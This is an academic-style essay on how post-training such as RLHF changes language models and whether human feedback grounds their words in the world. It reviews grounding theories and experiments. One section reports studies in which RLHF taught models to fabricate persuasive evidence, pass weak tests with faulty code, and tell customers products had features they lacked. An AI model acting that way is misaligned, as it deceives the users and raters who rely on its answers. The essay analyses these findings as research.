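This means multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three fillings for the sweater and β is 1.

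| Filling | Starting probability | Reward | Before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 0.85 | 1 | 2.311 | 89.2% |
| Leaves | 0.10 | 1 | 0.272 | 10.5% |
| Water | 0.05 | −2 | 0.007 | 0.3% |

The probability of water falls from 5% to about 0.3%. Clothes and leaves have the same reward, so clothes remain 8.5 times as likely as leaves, just as in the starting model. With a β of 3, the penalty keeps the model closer to where it started, and water falls only to 1.9%.

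The formula doesn't depend on why people dislike water, which fits the skeptic's description. But it also needs a reward for combinations that no rater has seen. Say the camper has a woolen hat instead, and the model initially gives "moss" a probability of 0.90 and "milk" 0.10. A reward model that has learned only that "sweater" and "water" go badly together has no basis for scoring milk below moss, and if the rewards are equal, milk stays at 10%. If it has instead learned that liquids run out of knitted things, it might give moss a reward of 1 and milk −2, and milk would fall to 0.6%.

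Both reward models fit the raters' choices about sweaters perfectly, so we can't tell from those choices which one training will produce. That depends largely on what the reward model learned in pretraining. If it already represents milk and water as similar because both can be poured, a bad mark for one will tend to lower the score of the other. Feedback tends to affect the language model in the same way, because all its answers depend on the same parameters, so making one answer less likely changes others too. Feedback can therefore teach a model more than a list of rated combinations, but how the model generalizes from it depends mostly on what it had learned before.

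### How much post-training adds

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The researchers called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 example answers, mostly from question-and-answer sites and how-to guides, and used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the examples, the researchers' model failed 20% of the time and gave excellent answers 45% of the time, not much worse than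 its usual performance.

A thousand examples can hardly contain much knowledge, so most of the model's must have come from pretraining. But the experiment did not train on human comparisons, and it measured success by what people preferred. It is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to produce answers people like, but weaker evidence about what RLHF can teach.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of post-training by comparing Llama-2-chat, which had been through RLHF, with its base model token by token. Llama-2-chat answered 1,000 requests. At each position in its answers, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token that the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it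 ranked lower mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In one answer about a dog breed, the base model ranked "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size first. Lin and colleagues also found that a fixed prompt with three examples could make some base models perform about as well as their tuned versions.

This method counts every token equally. If post-training changed a twenty-word answer only by replacing "water" with "leaves", 95% of the words would stay the same, but the advice would now work. The base model was also continuing text that the chat model had written, which made its predictions more likely to match. Even so, it would have ranked about 16 tokens of a 200-token answer outside its top three, and a few words such as "not" or "cannot" can reverse an answer's meaning.

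The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had said exactly what counts as knowledge or as a format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a length. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

C(T, δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a pretrained model θ

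The hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest programs they found, and shorter ones may exist.

The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Without an added program, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 characters of ordinary text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation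 matches a reference.

Getting the best results from a pretrained model could take much longer programs. SmolLM3's math score kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, so post-training had made the models' abilities much easier to reach. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because the developers had included training problems from the same math benchmark.

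This is strong evidence that pretrained models contain most of what these tasks require. It does not show that post-training adds only style, because even a short message can state a fact about the world. "Liquids run through cloth" is 25 characters, or 200 bits in ordinary text, and someone who had never seen a liquid could use it to rule out many bad pillow fillings.

### Evidence that the change goes deeper

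Post-training also improved the best scores obtained. SmolLM3's highest math score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, although a better program might still have got more out of the pretrained version. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), whose work Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot of further training, and concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis was incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that their definition allows for this because it includes the target score. A model might need only about 150 kilobytes to reach 78% and far more to reach 95%. Under this definition, the hypothesis can hold for moderate scores, but the last part of an ability may still take a great deal of learning after pretraining.

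The pattern that Lin and colleagues found is also less clear in models trained to reason at length before answering. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary models of 1.5 billion parameters. The share of positions where their next-token predictions differed fell to about 20% at first, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Size alone does not explain this, because the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model differed much less from those of the large one.

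Many of the differences were words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" at the start of a sentence. These words may affect more than style, because a model that writes "wait" may go on to find a mistake it would otherwise have missed. When Li and colleagues let the large model write the beginnings of sentences and a small one finish them, the pair kept 86 to 100% of the large model's performance on four sets of difficult questions. The openings also contained some of the content, so this does not isolate the effect of "wait". It still suggests that a few words in the right places can improve an answer as well as make it sound thoughtful.

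*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers, the successive steps in which a model processes each token, before and after training on example answers. It used a measure of similarity on which 1 means the same geometry. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The last layers turn the model's internal state into a prediction, so a larger change there is roughly what we would expect if training mostly changed how the model expresses itself.

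But Zhao and colleagues also trained a small number of extra weights and varied where they put them. Putting them only in the middle layers gave a score of 37.5% on grade-school math, compared with 28% when they were spread over all the layers. The largest changes are therefore not necessarily the most useful. None of these models had been through RLHF, so training on human comparisons might change different layers.

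RLHF changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it can affect both. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) calls it a mistake to think of RLHF as a removable filter on a neutral core. This counts against the idea that feedback changes only a model's wording, but it does not show that feedback adds knowledge, since the changes could also do damage.

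### Plausibility before and after instruction tuning

If example answers taught a model something about which situations are plausible, it should give plausible sentences the higher probability more often after training on those answers. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. It measured how often each model gave the plausible sentence a higher probability in pairs of similar sentences, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The table gives the percentages before and after tuning, along with the results for people, who rated the same sentences.

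| Implausible sentence | Mistral | Falcon | MPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The laptop bought the teacher" (impossible) | 95 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 93 → 93 | 100 |
| "The boy tutored the nanny" (unlikely) | 82 → 73 | 79 → 74 | 71 → 71 | 95 |
| "The actor won the battle" (unlikely) | 91 → 93 | 92 → 91 | 93 → 93 | 99 |

Most of the changes were small, and only three were statistically significant: Mistral's gain with the actor, its loss with the nanny and Falcon's loss with the laptop. The base models already had most of this knowledge, and instruction tuning did not generally improve it.

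Tuning had a larger effect when Kauf and colleagues asked the models directly. With one wording of the question, Mistral picked the plausible sentence from pairs like the one about the boy and the nanny 63% of the time before tuning and 84% afterwards. Comparing the probabilities the base model gave the two sentences, without asking it anything, had already produced about the same accuracy as the tuned model's answers. Tuning seems to have taught Mistral to report a difference it could already detect, which is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But the improvement depended on the wording of the question, and Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any prompt.

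Plausibility also depends on the situation, so a fixed list of acceptable word combinations is not enough to judge it. Kauf and colleagues tested this with sentences like "The girl had a little beak", which is odd on its own but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." All three base models gave "beak" a higher probability after the canary sentence than after one about a cute child, in 97 to 99% of items. After tuning, the figures were 90 to 96%. The models used the context, but they could have done so without working out that a costume can include a beak, because "canary" and "beak" are related words and the sentence about the child contained no such clue.

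These results are about instruction tuning, not RLHF. A direct test of RLHF would compare the same model immediately before and after that stage.

### When approval and truth separate

When models learn from human comparisons, raters may prefer a wrong answer, a risk that example answers mostly avoid. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what developers want, what people approve of, and what the reward model predicts. Training directly raises only the last of these.

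In one experiment, models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and in another they wrote programs. People had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and 10 minutes for each program. RLHF increased people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

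| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When defending a wrong answer, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges thought of. In one case, the judges found a fault in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but found none in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

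The models got better at sounding right without being right more often, which would strongly support the skeptic's thesis if the experiment had not been flawed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the passage that the question was about. The model in training received such a short extract that about 86% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. Neither input contained enough information to identify the correct answer, so training could only reward persuasive arguments.

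Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and guessing would give 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they do not dispute that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead.

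A reward model that is given only an argument teaches a model how to argue. The reward model that was given the passage favored answers that agreed with the passage, even though it had learned from people's general preferences. Feedback can therefore teach more than acceptable wording if the judge can check the words against something. In this experiment the judge could check them only against another text, so the result shows that feedback can reflect what a text says, but it does not show that the model's words are connected to the world.

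*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where the model has facts that the rater lacks. An assistant sees a table of products, and a customer who cannot see it asks for a feature, such as a particular screen resolution. The table below shows how often an 8-billion-parameter assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant could see | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
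|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table does not say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it separately, in a multiple-choice format, and used the probability of its answer as an estimate of what it believed. They then calculated a "bullshit index":

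BI = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

The index is 1 if a model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs and 0 if they depend on its beliefs completely, whether the model always says what it believes or always says the opposite. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become less committed to telling the truth, but not much more confused about it. Multiple-choice answers are also model output, so they measure belief imperfectly, but they show that the model could still give the information in another format.

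This supports the skeptic in part, because training changed what the model told customers without improving its knowledge of the products. But the model learned more than a set of approved phrases. "This television supports 8K" and "This television does not support 8K" make different claims, and the model learned to choose the pleasing one regardless of what was in the table. Outside shopping, on a test with 100 other kinds of assistant, four forms of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and claims without evidence, also became 8 to 10 percentage points more common.

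The assistants in this experiment came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which the feedback came from a larger language model rather than from people. The model played a customer, made a purchase and rated the service. The study also tested telling this simulated customer how the purchase had turned out before asking for a rating. It scored each outcome as −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of rating, but the average score rose only when the customer knew the outcome first, and fell below zero when ratings were immediate.

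Training on outcomes also improved the model's results on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthful answers, while training on immediate ratings made them worse. Both methods used ratings of text about shopping and affected answers on subjects that no rater had covered, but they differed in what the raters knew. That knowledge should matter in a similar way for the camper's pillow. A rater who has only read the advice can say whether it sounds sensible, but one who has slept on a sweater full of leaves might also report that it was damp and prickly.

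These experiments do not settle the philosophical question of whether rewarding a model based on outcomes makes its words refer to sweaters and televisions.

### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

When a program can check the answer, developers don't have to rely on the rater's impressions, so a confident tone doesn't affect the reward. A model that writes code earns a reward of 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not. For a math problem, the program can compare the final number with the known answer. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

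A checker can still be a poor guide to what people want. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs automatically, using only the two easiest tests for each problem, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the model's answers became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. A proof checker is harder to exploit, but someone must first translate the problem into its formal language. If the translation is wrong, the model may be rewarded for proving something else.

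There is also a dispute about whether such rewards give a model new abilities or only make it use old ones more reliably. The formula for RLHF shows why this is hard to answer. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The best solution is then

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With a β of 0.1, training would take a model from solving the problem 1% of the time to solving it 99.6% of the time. A model with no chance of solving it would still have none. Training would therefore add nothing that the starting model could not do, but most people would say that a student who went from 1% to nearly 100% had learned something.

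In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a base model that succeeds 2% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with automatic rewards did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but that the base models caught up and often overtook them with many. They concluded that the training had made models more likely to find solutions the base models could already produce, and had sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

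An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true. The base model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

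Success after many attempts can overstate a model's ability, though, because when the answer is a small whole number, the model can eventually hit it by guessing or by faulty reasoning. A proof checker largely removes this problem, because the whole argument has to be correct. And for anyone who can't check 256 candidate answers, going from 2% to 95% turns a useless model into a useful one.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied later in 2025 that Yue's training runs might have been too short. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems, and it learned to solve some tasks on which the starting model had failed every attempt. The starting model had already learned from another model's written-out reasoning, so it was not a base model. Still, the result counts against the idea that automatic rewards can only sharpen abilities a model already has. The formula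 for p* treats each problem separately, but training a network on easy problems also changes how it handles hard ones. Halfway through training, it may begin to solve a problem it could never have solved at the start, and the reward can then reinforce those solutions.

Both studies used models that are small by present standards, so neither shows the limit of what larger models can achieve with longer training. Both also concern problems whose answers a program can check, unlike the question of whether a hat full of moss makes a comfortable pillow. For advice like that, a model still depends on pretraining and on raters who usually judge the answer without trying it.

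## The argument that human feedback connects words to the world

Rewarding a model for accurate answers can make it more accurate, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can also connect the model's words to the world. This is their solution to the vector grounding problem, the question of whether the vectors inside a model can be about dogs or rainstorms even if nobody interprets them that way. They borrow a theory that philosophers developed for animals, and the main doubt is whether human feedback fits that theory.

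### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics is a theory that explains what an internal state is about partly by what the state is for. The usual example is a frog, whose eyes contain cells that respond to small, dark, moving things. When the cells fire, the frog snaps. Flies usually cause the firing, so it carries information about flies, as smoke carries information about fire.

Information alone can't explain what a state is about, because every effect carries information about its causes. It also can't explain how a state could be mistaken. If someone rolls a pellet past the frog, the cells fire as they do for any small, dark, moving thing, and nothing about the information they carry makes that response a mistake.

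Teleosemantics adds a history of selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals alive and the noise did not. Similarly, frogs still have these cells because the cells helped earlier frogs catch flies. The firing is therefore about flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. The firing doesn't have to be accurate most of the time to be about flies. A prey animal may treat every rustle as a predator, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but its alarm is still about predators. Learning can also be a form of selection, so the theory might apply to a trained network.

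### From accurate answers to reference

Applied to language models, the argument has five steps:

1. An internal state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training has kept it for that reason.
2. People write in response to the world, so the states a model learns from their text carry information about the world.
3. Pretraining keeps states that help predict the next token, which is a task within language.
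4. Feedback that rewards factual accuracy keeps states because they help the model give answers that match the world.
5. Some internal states of a model trained on such feedback are therefore about things in the world, and so are the answers they help produce.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give several reasons for thinking that text carries information about the world. Writers tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for related things close together. Information can also pass from person to person, as when people learn about enriched uranium without encountering any. A model would be one more link in this chain.

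However, someone who reads about uranium already knows from experience what metal is. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad argues that a model can explain a new word to such a person without being grounded itself, as a dictionary can, so useful explanations don't show that their source is grounded. In a 2026 essay, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from animals because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world. But their theory requires only that information about the world reach the model, however indirectly.

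Feedback is supposed to supply the function. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. This training will tend to preserve a state that helps the model get facts right, because of how that state relates to the facts. If the model later says something false, it has failed at what training shaped it to do, just as the frog fails when it snaps at the pellet.

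This conclusion does not imply that a model understands language or is conscious. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is, and a model's states could be about uranium in the same limited way. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states may not match human concepts, because its categories may be whichever ones best serve prediction and reward.

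### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 version of the paper relied mainly on RLHF. For models without it, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model might see some color names with their RGB codes and be asked for the code for "cyan". The right answer depends on what cyan looks like. They accepted that this learning does not outlast the prompt, but counted it as genuine because other researchers had found that it works like a temporary change to the model's weights. This argument was weak, because a few examples in a prompt can steer a model without retaining any of its states on the basis of their success.

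The revised paper of February 2026 covers training on preferences more generally and adds a separate, more tentative argument that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough to establish reference. The best example is the board-game model Othello-GPT, which kept track of the board because this helped it predict moves. Editing its internal representation of the board changed its predictions. The revision also adds in-context learning as a possible source of reference in limited domains like this one.

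This is hard to extend from games to ordinary text. Othello transcripts contain only legal moves, so a model has to follow the rules to predict them well. But a model predicting an article by someone who believes a popular myth does better by tracking the belief than the truth. It is also unclear what Othello-GPT's states are about, since a program generated most of its games without a physical board or discs.

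### Why images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient

If reference requires only information and the right history of selection, a text-only model can refer to things without a camera or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding either one doesn't guarantee reference. They consider CLIP, a model trained to give similar vectors to images and their captions, a poor candidate for reference because its training rewarded matching two kinds of data rather than accuracy about the world.

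This seems too strict. Someone who captions a photograph "a dog on a beach" has usually looked at it, so whether the caption fits depends on whether there was a dog. If a rater's judgement can connect a model to the world, it is not obvious why a captioner's judgement can't.

Their argument about bodies is stronger. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke requests into simple steps, and separate software carried them out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so on this theory its words did not come to refer to anything new. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics train on images, instructions and movements together. This training keeps internal states that help the robot succeed, so those states may acquire functions that involve the objects it handles.

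### Whether feedback selects for truth or for approval

The simplified example assumes that judges always recognize the truth. Real raters reward what looks true to them, and the experiments on RLHF show that their approval can rise without an increase in accuracy. The selected function may therefore be to please raters, which a model could fulfill by telling them a convincing falsehood.

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about what a frog's internal state represents when it snaps at a fly. Most small, dark, moving things around a pond are flies, so selection for catching either favored the same frogs. Ruth Millikan holds that the state is about food, because snapping helped frogs survive only when it got them food. Karen Neander holds that it is about small, dark, moving things, because those are what the frog's cells respond to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries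 are misguided if one treats theories of content as scientific explanations. Their reply is reasonable when both descriptions explain the frog's behavior equally well, but it works less well for models, because a model that tracks the truth and one that tracks raters' beliefs will give different answers whenever the raters are wrong. A model also earns the full reward for a false answer that a rater believes, whereas a frog gets no food from snapping at a pellet.

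How serious the problem is depends on why raters approve of an answer. A farmer breeds from the dogs that bring in the sheep, while a show judge gives prizes to dogs that look as though they could. Both decide which dogs succeed, but only the farmer selects for something that involves sheep. Similarly, a rater who looks up the date of a battle bases approval on the date itself, while one who is won over by a confident tone rewards how the answer sounds. If raters checked answers about battles but not about wine, the same model could have states that are about battles and states that only help it sound convincing about wine.

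In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's essay, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that regulate temperature, to guide successful behavior, and that a human judges the success either way. The example of dog breeding partly answers this objection, since a dog's skills can be directed at sheep even though a farmer bred it for them. But Kryszak's comparison does suggest that this kind of reference is easy to achieve, since a well-tuned thermostat might have a state that is about the temperature of a room.

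When raters check facts, they are more likely to approve of an answer because it is true, at least on subjects their sources cover. Rewards from automatic tests favor states in the model that track what programs do, but the function of those states is to track only what the tests check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, they selected for passing those tests rather than for writing correct programs.

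Tools may add less than expected. A model that can look up today's temperature has better information, but its states gain no new function unless training depends on the result, as with SayCan. A model trained to book train tickets, and rewarded only when the right ticket arrives, would meet this condition. In that case, Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is an open question whether the content belongs to the language model or to the whole system, including its memory and tools.

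Even if raters are accurate, the argument has a problem with timing. A model probably learns which cities are capitals during pretraining, before anyone rewards it for accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that selection includes keeping what already exists, and that useful states persist through later training because they are accurate. But a state may also persist because later training didn't happen to change it. RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving far from the starting model, and this penalty protects inaccurate states as well as accurate ones.

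The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied is a difficult case for the argument. After RLHF, it could still report the facts about the products, even though the training had rewarded it for telling customers something else. Approval from raters is therefore very unlikely to explain why it still knew which features were missing. To test whether feedback selects for accuracy, researchers could train copies of one model with reliable and unreliable raters and compare which internal states remain. If the same states remained in both, the accuracy of the feedback would not explain why they persisted.

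### Words that inherit their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen proposed in 2024 that a model's words could refer to things because of the history of the words in its input, which does not require human feedback. As Rhee describes it, they start from externalism, the view that a word's reference depends on how a community has used it, not on what each speaker knows or has experienced. In a well-known example from Saul Kripke, many people have heard only that Giuseppe Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had in fact discovered earlier. When they say "Peano", they still refer to Peano, not Dedekind, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano.

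A model's training text comes from such chains, so its "Peano" may refer to Peano too. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the letters would refer to nobody. In 2025 Koch extended this idea, arguing that models can inherit the reference of proper names and some related terms. On this view, a base model's words can refer before any rater has seen them. Its statements don't need feedback to be about Peano, though feedback may make them more accurate.

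One objection is that Kripke's chains depend on intentions. Someone who hears a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, so someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not talking about the emperor. If models have no intentions, the chain may end with the last human writer. A defender could reply that training makes a model use "Napoleon" as people do, which might replace the intention. This reply brings the view closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière's, because reference then depends on what training does to the model as well as on the history of the word.

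Inheritance may also make reference too easy. A phone keyboard that suggests "Napoleon" after "Emperor" also got the name from people. Its suggestion may refer to Napoleon, as an entry in a printed index does, but we learn very little about the keyboard from that.

The theory also has trouble with names that a model invents. Suppose a model finds a fault in someone's program, makes up a name for it and uses the name for the rest of the conversation. No earlier speaker used that name for that fault, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the name refers to the fault because an internal state of the model tracks it, provided that training selected the model's ability to track such faults.

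### Havlík's case against the demand for reference

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) rejects the demand for referential grounding as a myth. He cites William Rapaport, who compared grounding the word "cat" in the world to adding a real cat to every dictionary. Grounding the other words would mean adding the rest of the world too. Havlík argues that pointing at a cat doesn't help either, because it connects the word only to a person's internal representation of cats, which changes with experience. And since "cat" applies to countless animals, no single experience could give the word its meaning.

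Havlík instead argues that an expression's meaning is its set of relations to all the other expressions in a body of text. The text must be large enough that adding more would not change what its parts mean. He holds that pointing helps people coordinate their language with the world but gives words no meaning. Since models learn the relations between expressions, he concludes that they can understand language, which is more than Coelho Mollo and Millière claim.

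Havlík's objections work against the idea that a single act of pointing fixes a word's meaning, but teleosemantics relies on a history of many cases. Change doesn't prevent reference either, since a revised map of Prague is still a map of Prague. Putnam's shuffle also works on a whole body of text, so Havlík has to accept that the text doesn't settle whether "cat" refers to cats. He can say that nothing about meaning is missing, but he still needs pointing to coordinate words with things, and that coordination is much of what other philosophers want from reference.

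Havlík also asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect a theory of content to explain errors and to predict what happens when researchers alter a model's internal state. But the researchers who edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board could predict the effects without knowing why training had preserved it. Training history seems mainly to provide a standard for counting an output as a mistake, and may add little to predictions of what the model will do.

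### Referential profiles

Rhee, a physicist, agrees that reference can pass through text but thinks philosophers too often picture it as a hook between one word and one thing. Rhee instead proposes the referential profile, the organized set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and corrections that people use to keep track of what they are talking about. "Paris" makes people think of France in a geography lesson and the Louvre in a conversation about art, and they can distinguish the city from Paris, Texas. Two speakers may associate different things with Paris and still refer to the same place, because they can correct each other. Rhee argues that we judge what other people refer to by these abilities, since we cannot look into their minds.

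A model has no memories of Paris, but it can learn from how people use the name. Rhee explains how pretraining stores these patterns, starting from the slope of the prediction error with respect to each token's score:

slope for token v = p(v) − 1 if v is the actual next token, and p(v) otherwise

Suppose a model reads "Paris is the capital of" and gives "France" a probability of 0.7, "Texas" 0.2 and "fashion" 0.1. If the next word is "France", the slopes of the loss with respect to the three words' scores are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope, raising "France" and lowering the other two, "Texas" most. Over many contexts, the model learns which continuations go with which profile. On this account, a fluent false answer often comes from activating the wrong profile.

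The formula works the same way on false or random text, so it explains how a model stores a profile but not what makes that profile one of Paris. Rhee accepts that mathematics "does not create reference from nothing" and relies on the history of human use to supply the reference. It is also unclear how good a profile has to be. People who believe only one thing about Peano, and a false one, have a very poor profile of him but still refer to him. Profiles therefore seem better at explaining how well a person or model can use a name than at settling what the name refers to.

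### Where these accounts part

| Account | What reference or meaning depends on | Can a base model have it? | Does the model understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad | A basic stock of words that the learner has connected to things through its own senses | No | No |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about a thing and selection for carrying it | Perhaps, in limited domains such as games | They do not claim so |
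| Mandelkern and Linzen | Descent from people's use of the word | Yes, if that history is enough | Their argument concerns only reference |
| Havlík | Relations among expressions in a whole body of text | Yes, without referring to anything | It can |
| Rhee | Human use, stored in the model as profiles | Yes, in a derivative form | No |

Feedback is central only to Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, because they think a state must have a function before it can misrepresent anything. Mandelkern and Linzen can explain a false statement without attributing any function to the model's states. If a base model writes that Peano discovered the axioms first, the sentence is false because "Peano" refers to Peano, and Dedekind discovered them before he did.

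## Testing uses of objects that no text describes

Unlike most accounts of reference, *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, by the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson (2000), predicts which questions a model will get wrong. It argues that symbols with no connection to perception or action "cannot, in principle, capture the meaning of novel situations". If so, a system that works only with such symbols should be unable to tell a sensible new use of an object from a senseless one.

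A model that recommends a towel for wet feet may be repeating a common piece of text. If nobody has written about drying feet with a shirt or with a pair of glasses, the model has to use what it has learned about shirts and glasses to work out whether either would dry them. A model that has learned only which words go together has very little basis for an answer.

### The Indexical Hypothesis

Glenberg and Robertson's Indexical Hypothesis holds that readers understand a sentence in three steps. To understand "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb," a reader first links "the chair" to a real chair in the room, or to a mental representation that preserves how chairs look. Next, the reader works out the chair's affordances, the actions it makes possible for a particular agent. A person can sit on a chair but an elephant can't, and an adult who can lift the chair can use it for protection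 from a snarling dog. Finally, the reader combines the affordances into one scene, using the grammar of the sentence to put Jareb on the chair rather than under it. If Jareb is a pet fish, the affordances can't be combined and the sentence makes no sense.

The hypothesis explains why it sounds absurd to say that Erik dried his feet with his glasses, and why it wouldn't if Erik were clowning around in a huge pair of glasses carved out of sponge. Understanding the sentence depends on what the glasses are like. But readers learn about the sponge from words too, so the example leaves open whether they must learn such things through the senses.

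### Latent semantic analysis

Their main target was latent semantic analysis (LSA), the method that did about as well on synonym questions as non-native applicants to English-speaking universities. LSA starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each passage of text. A standard mathematical procedure then compresses the table so that each word has a vector of some 300 to 400 numbers. Two words that never share a passage can still have similar vectors if they occur in similar passages. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and LSA uses the cosine between two sentences' vectors to measure how well the sentences fit together.

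Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, two of the method's developers, proposed it in 1997 as a possible theory of how people acquire all their knowledge. *Latent semantic analysis (LSA), a disembodied learning machine, acquires human word meaning* (1999) presented LSA as a counterexample to the idea that human-like knowledge requires a body. Glenberg and Robertson were therefore testing a theory of human meaning, although many people used the method only to search documents.

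### Sweaters, matchbooks and tiles

The example of the camper's sweater comes from their first experiment, which had 18 scenarios with three endings each. In one ending, the character used an object in an unfamiliar but feasible way. In another, the character used an object that wouldn't work, and in the third, the character used a familiar solution.

| Situation | Feasible | Infeasible | Familiar |
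|---|---|---|---|
| Marissa forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater | Leaves | Water | Clothes |
| Mike needs to cover his face in a freezing wind | Newspaper | Matchbook | Ski mask |
| Erik has been wading and dries his feet | Shirt | Glasses | Towel |

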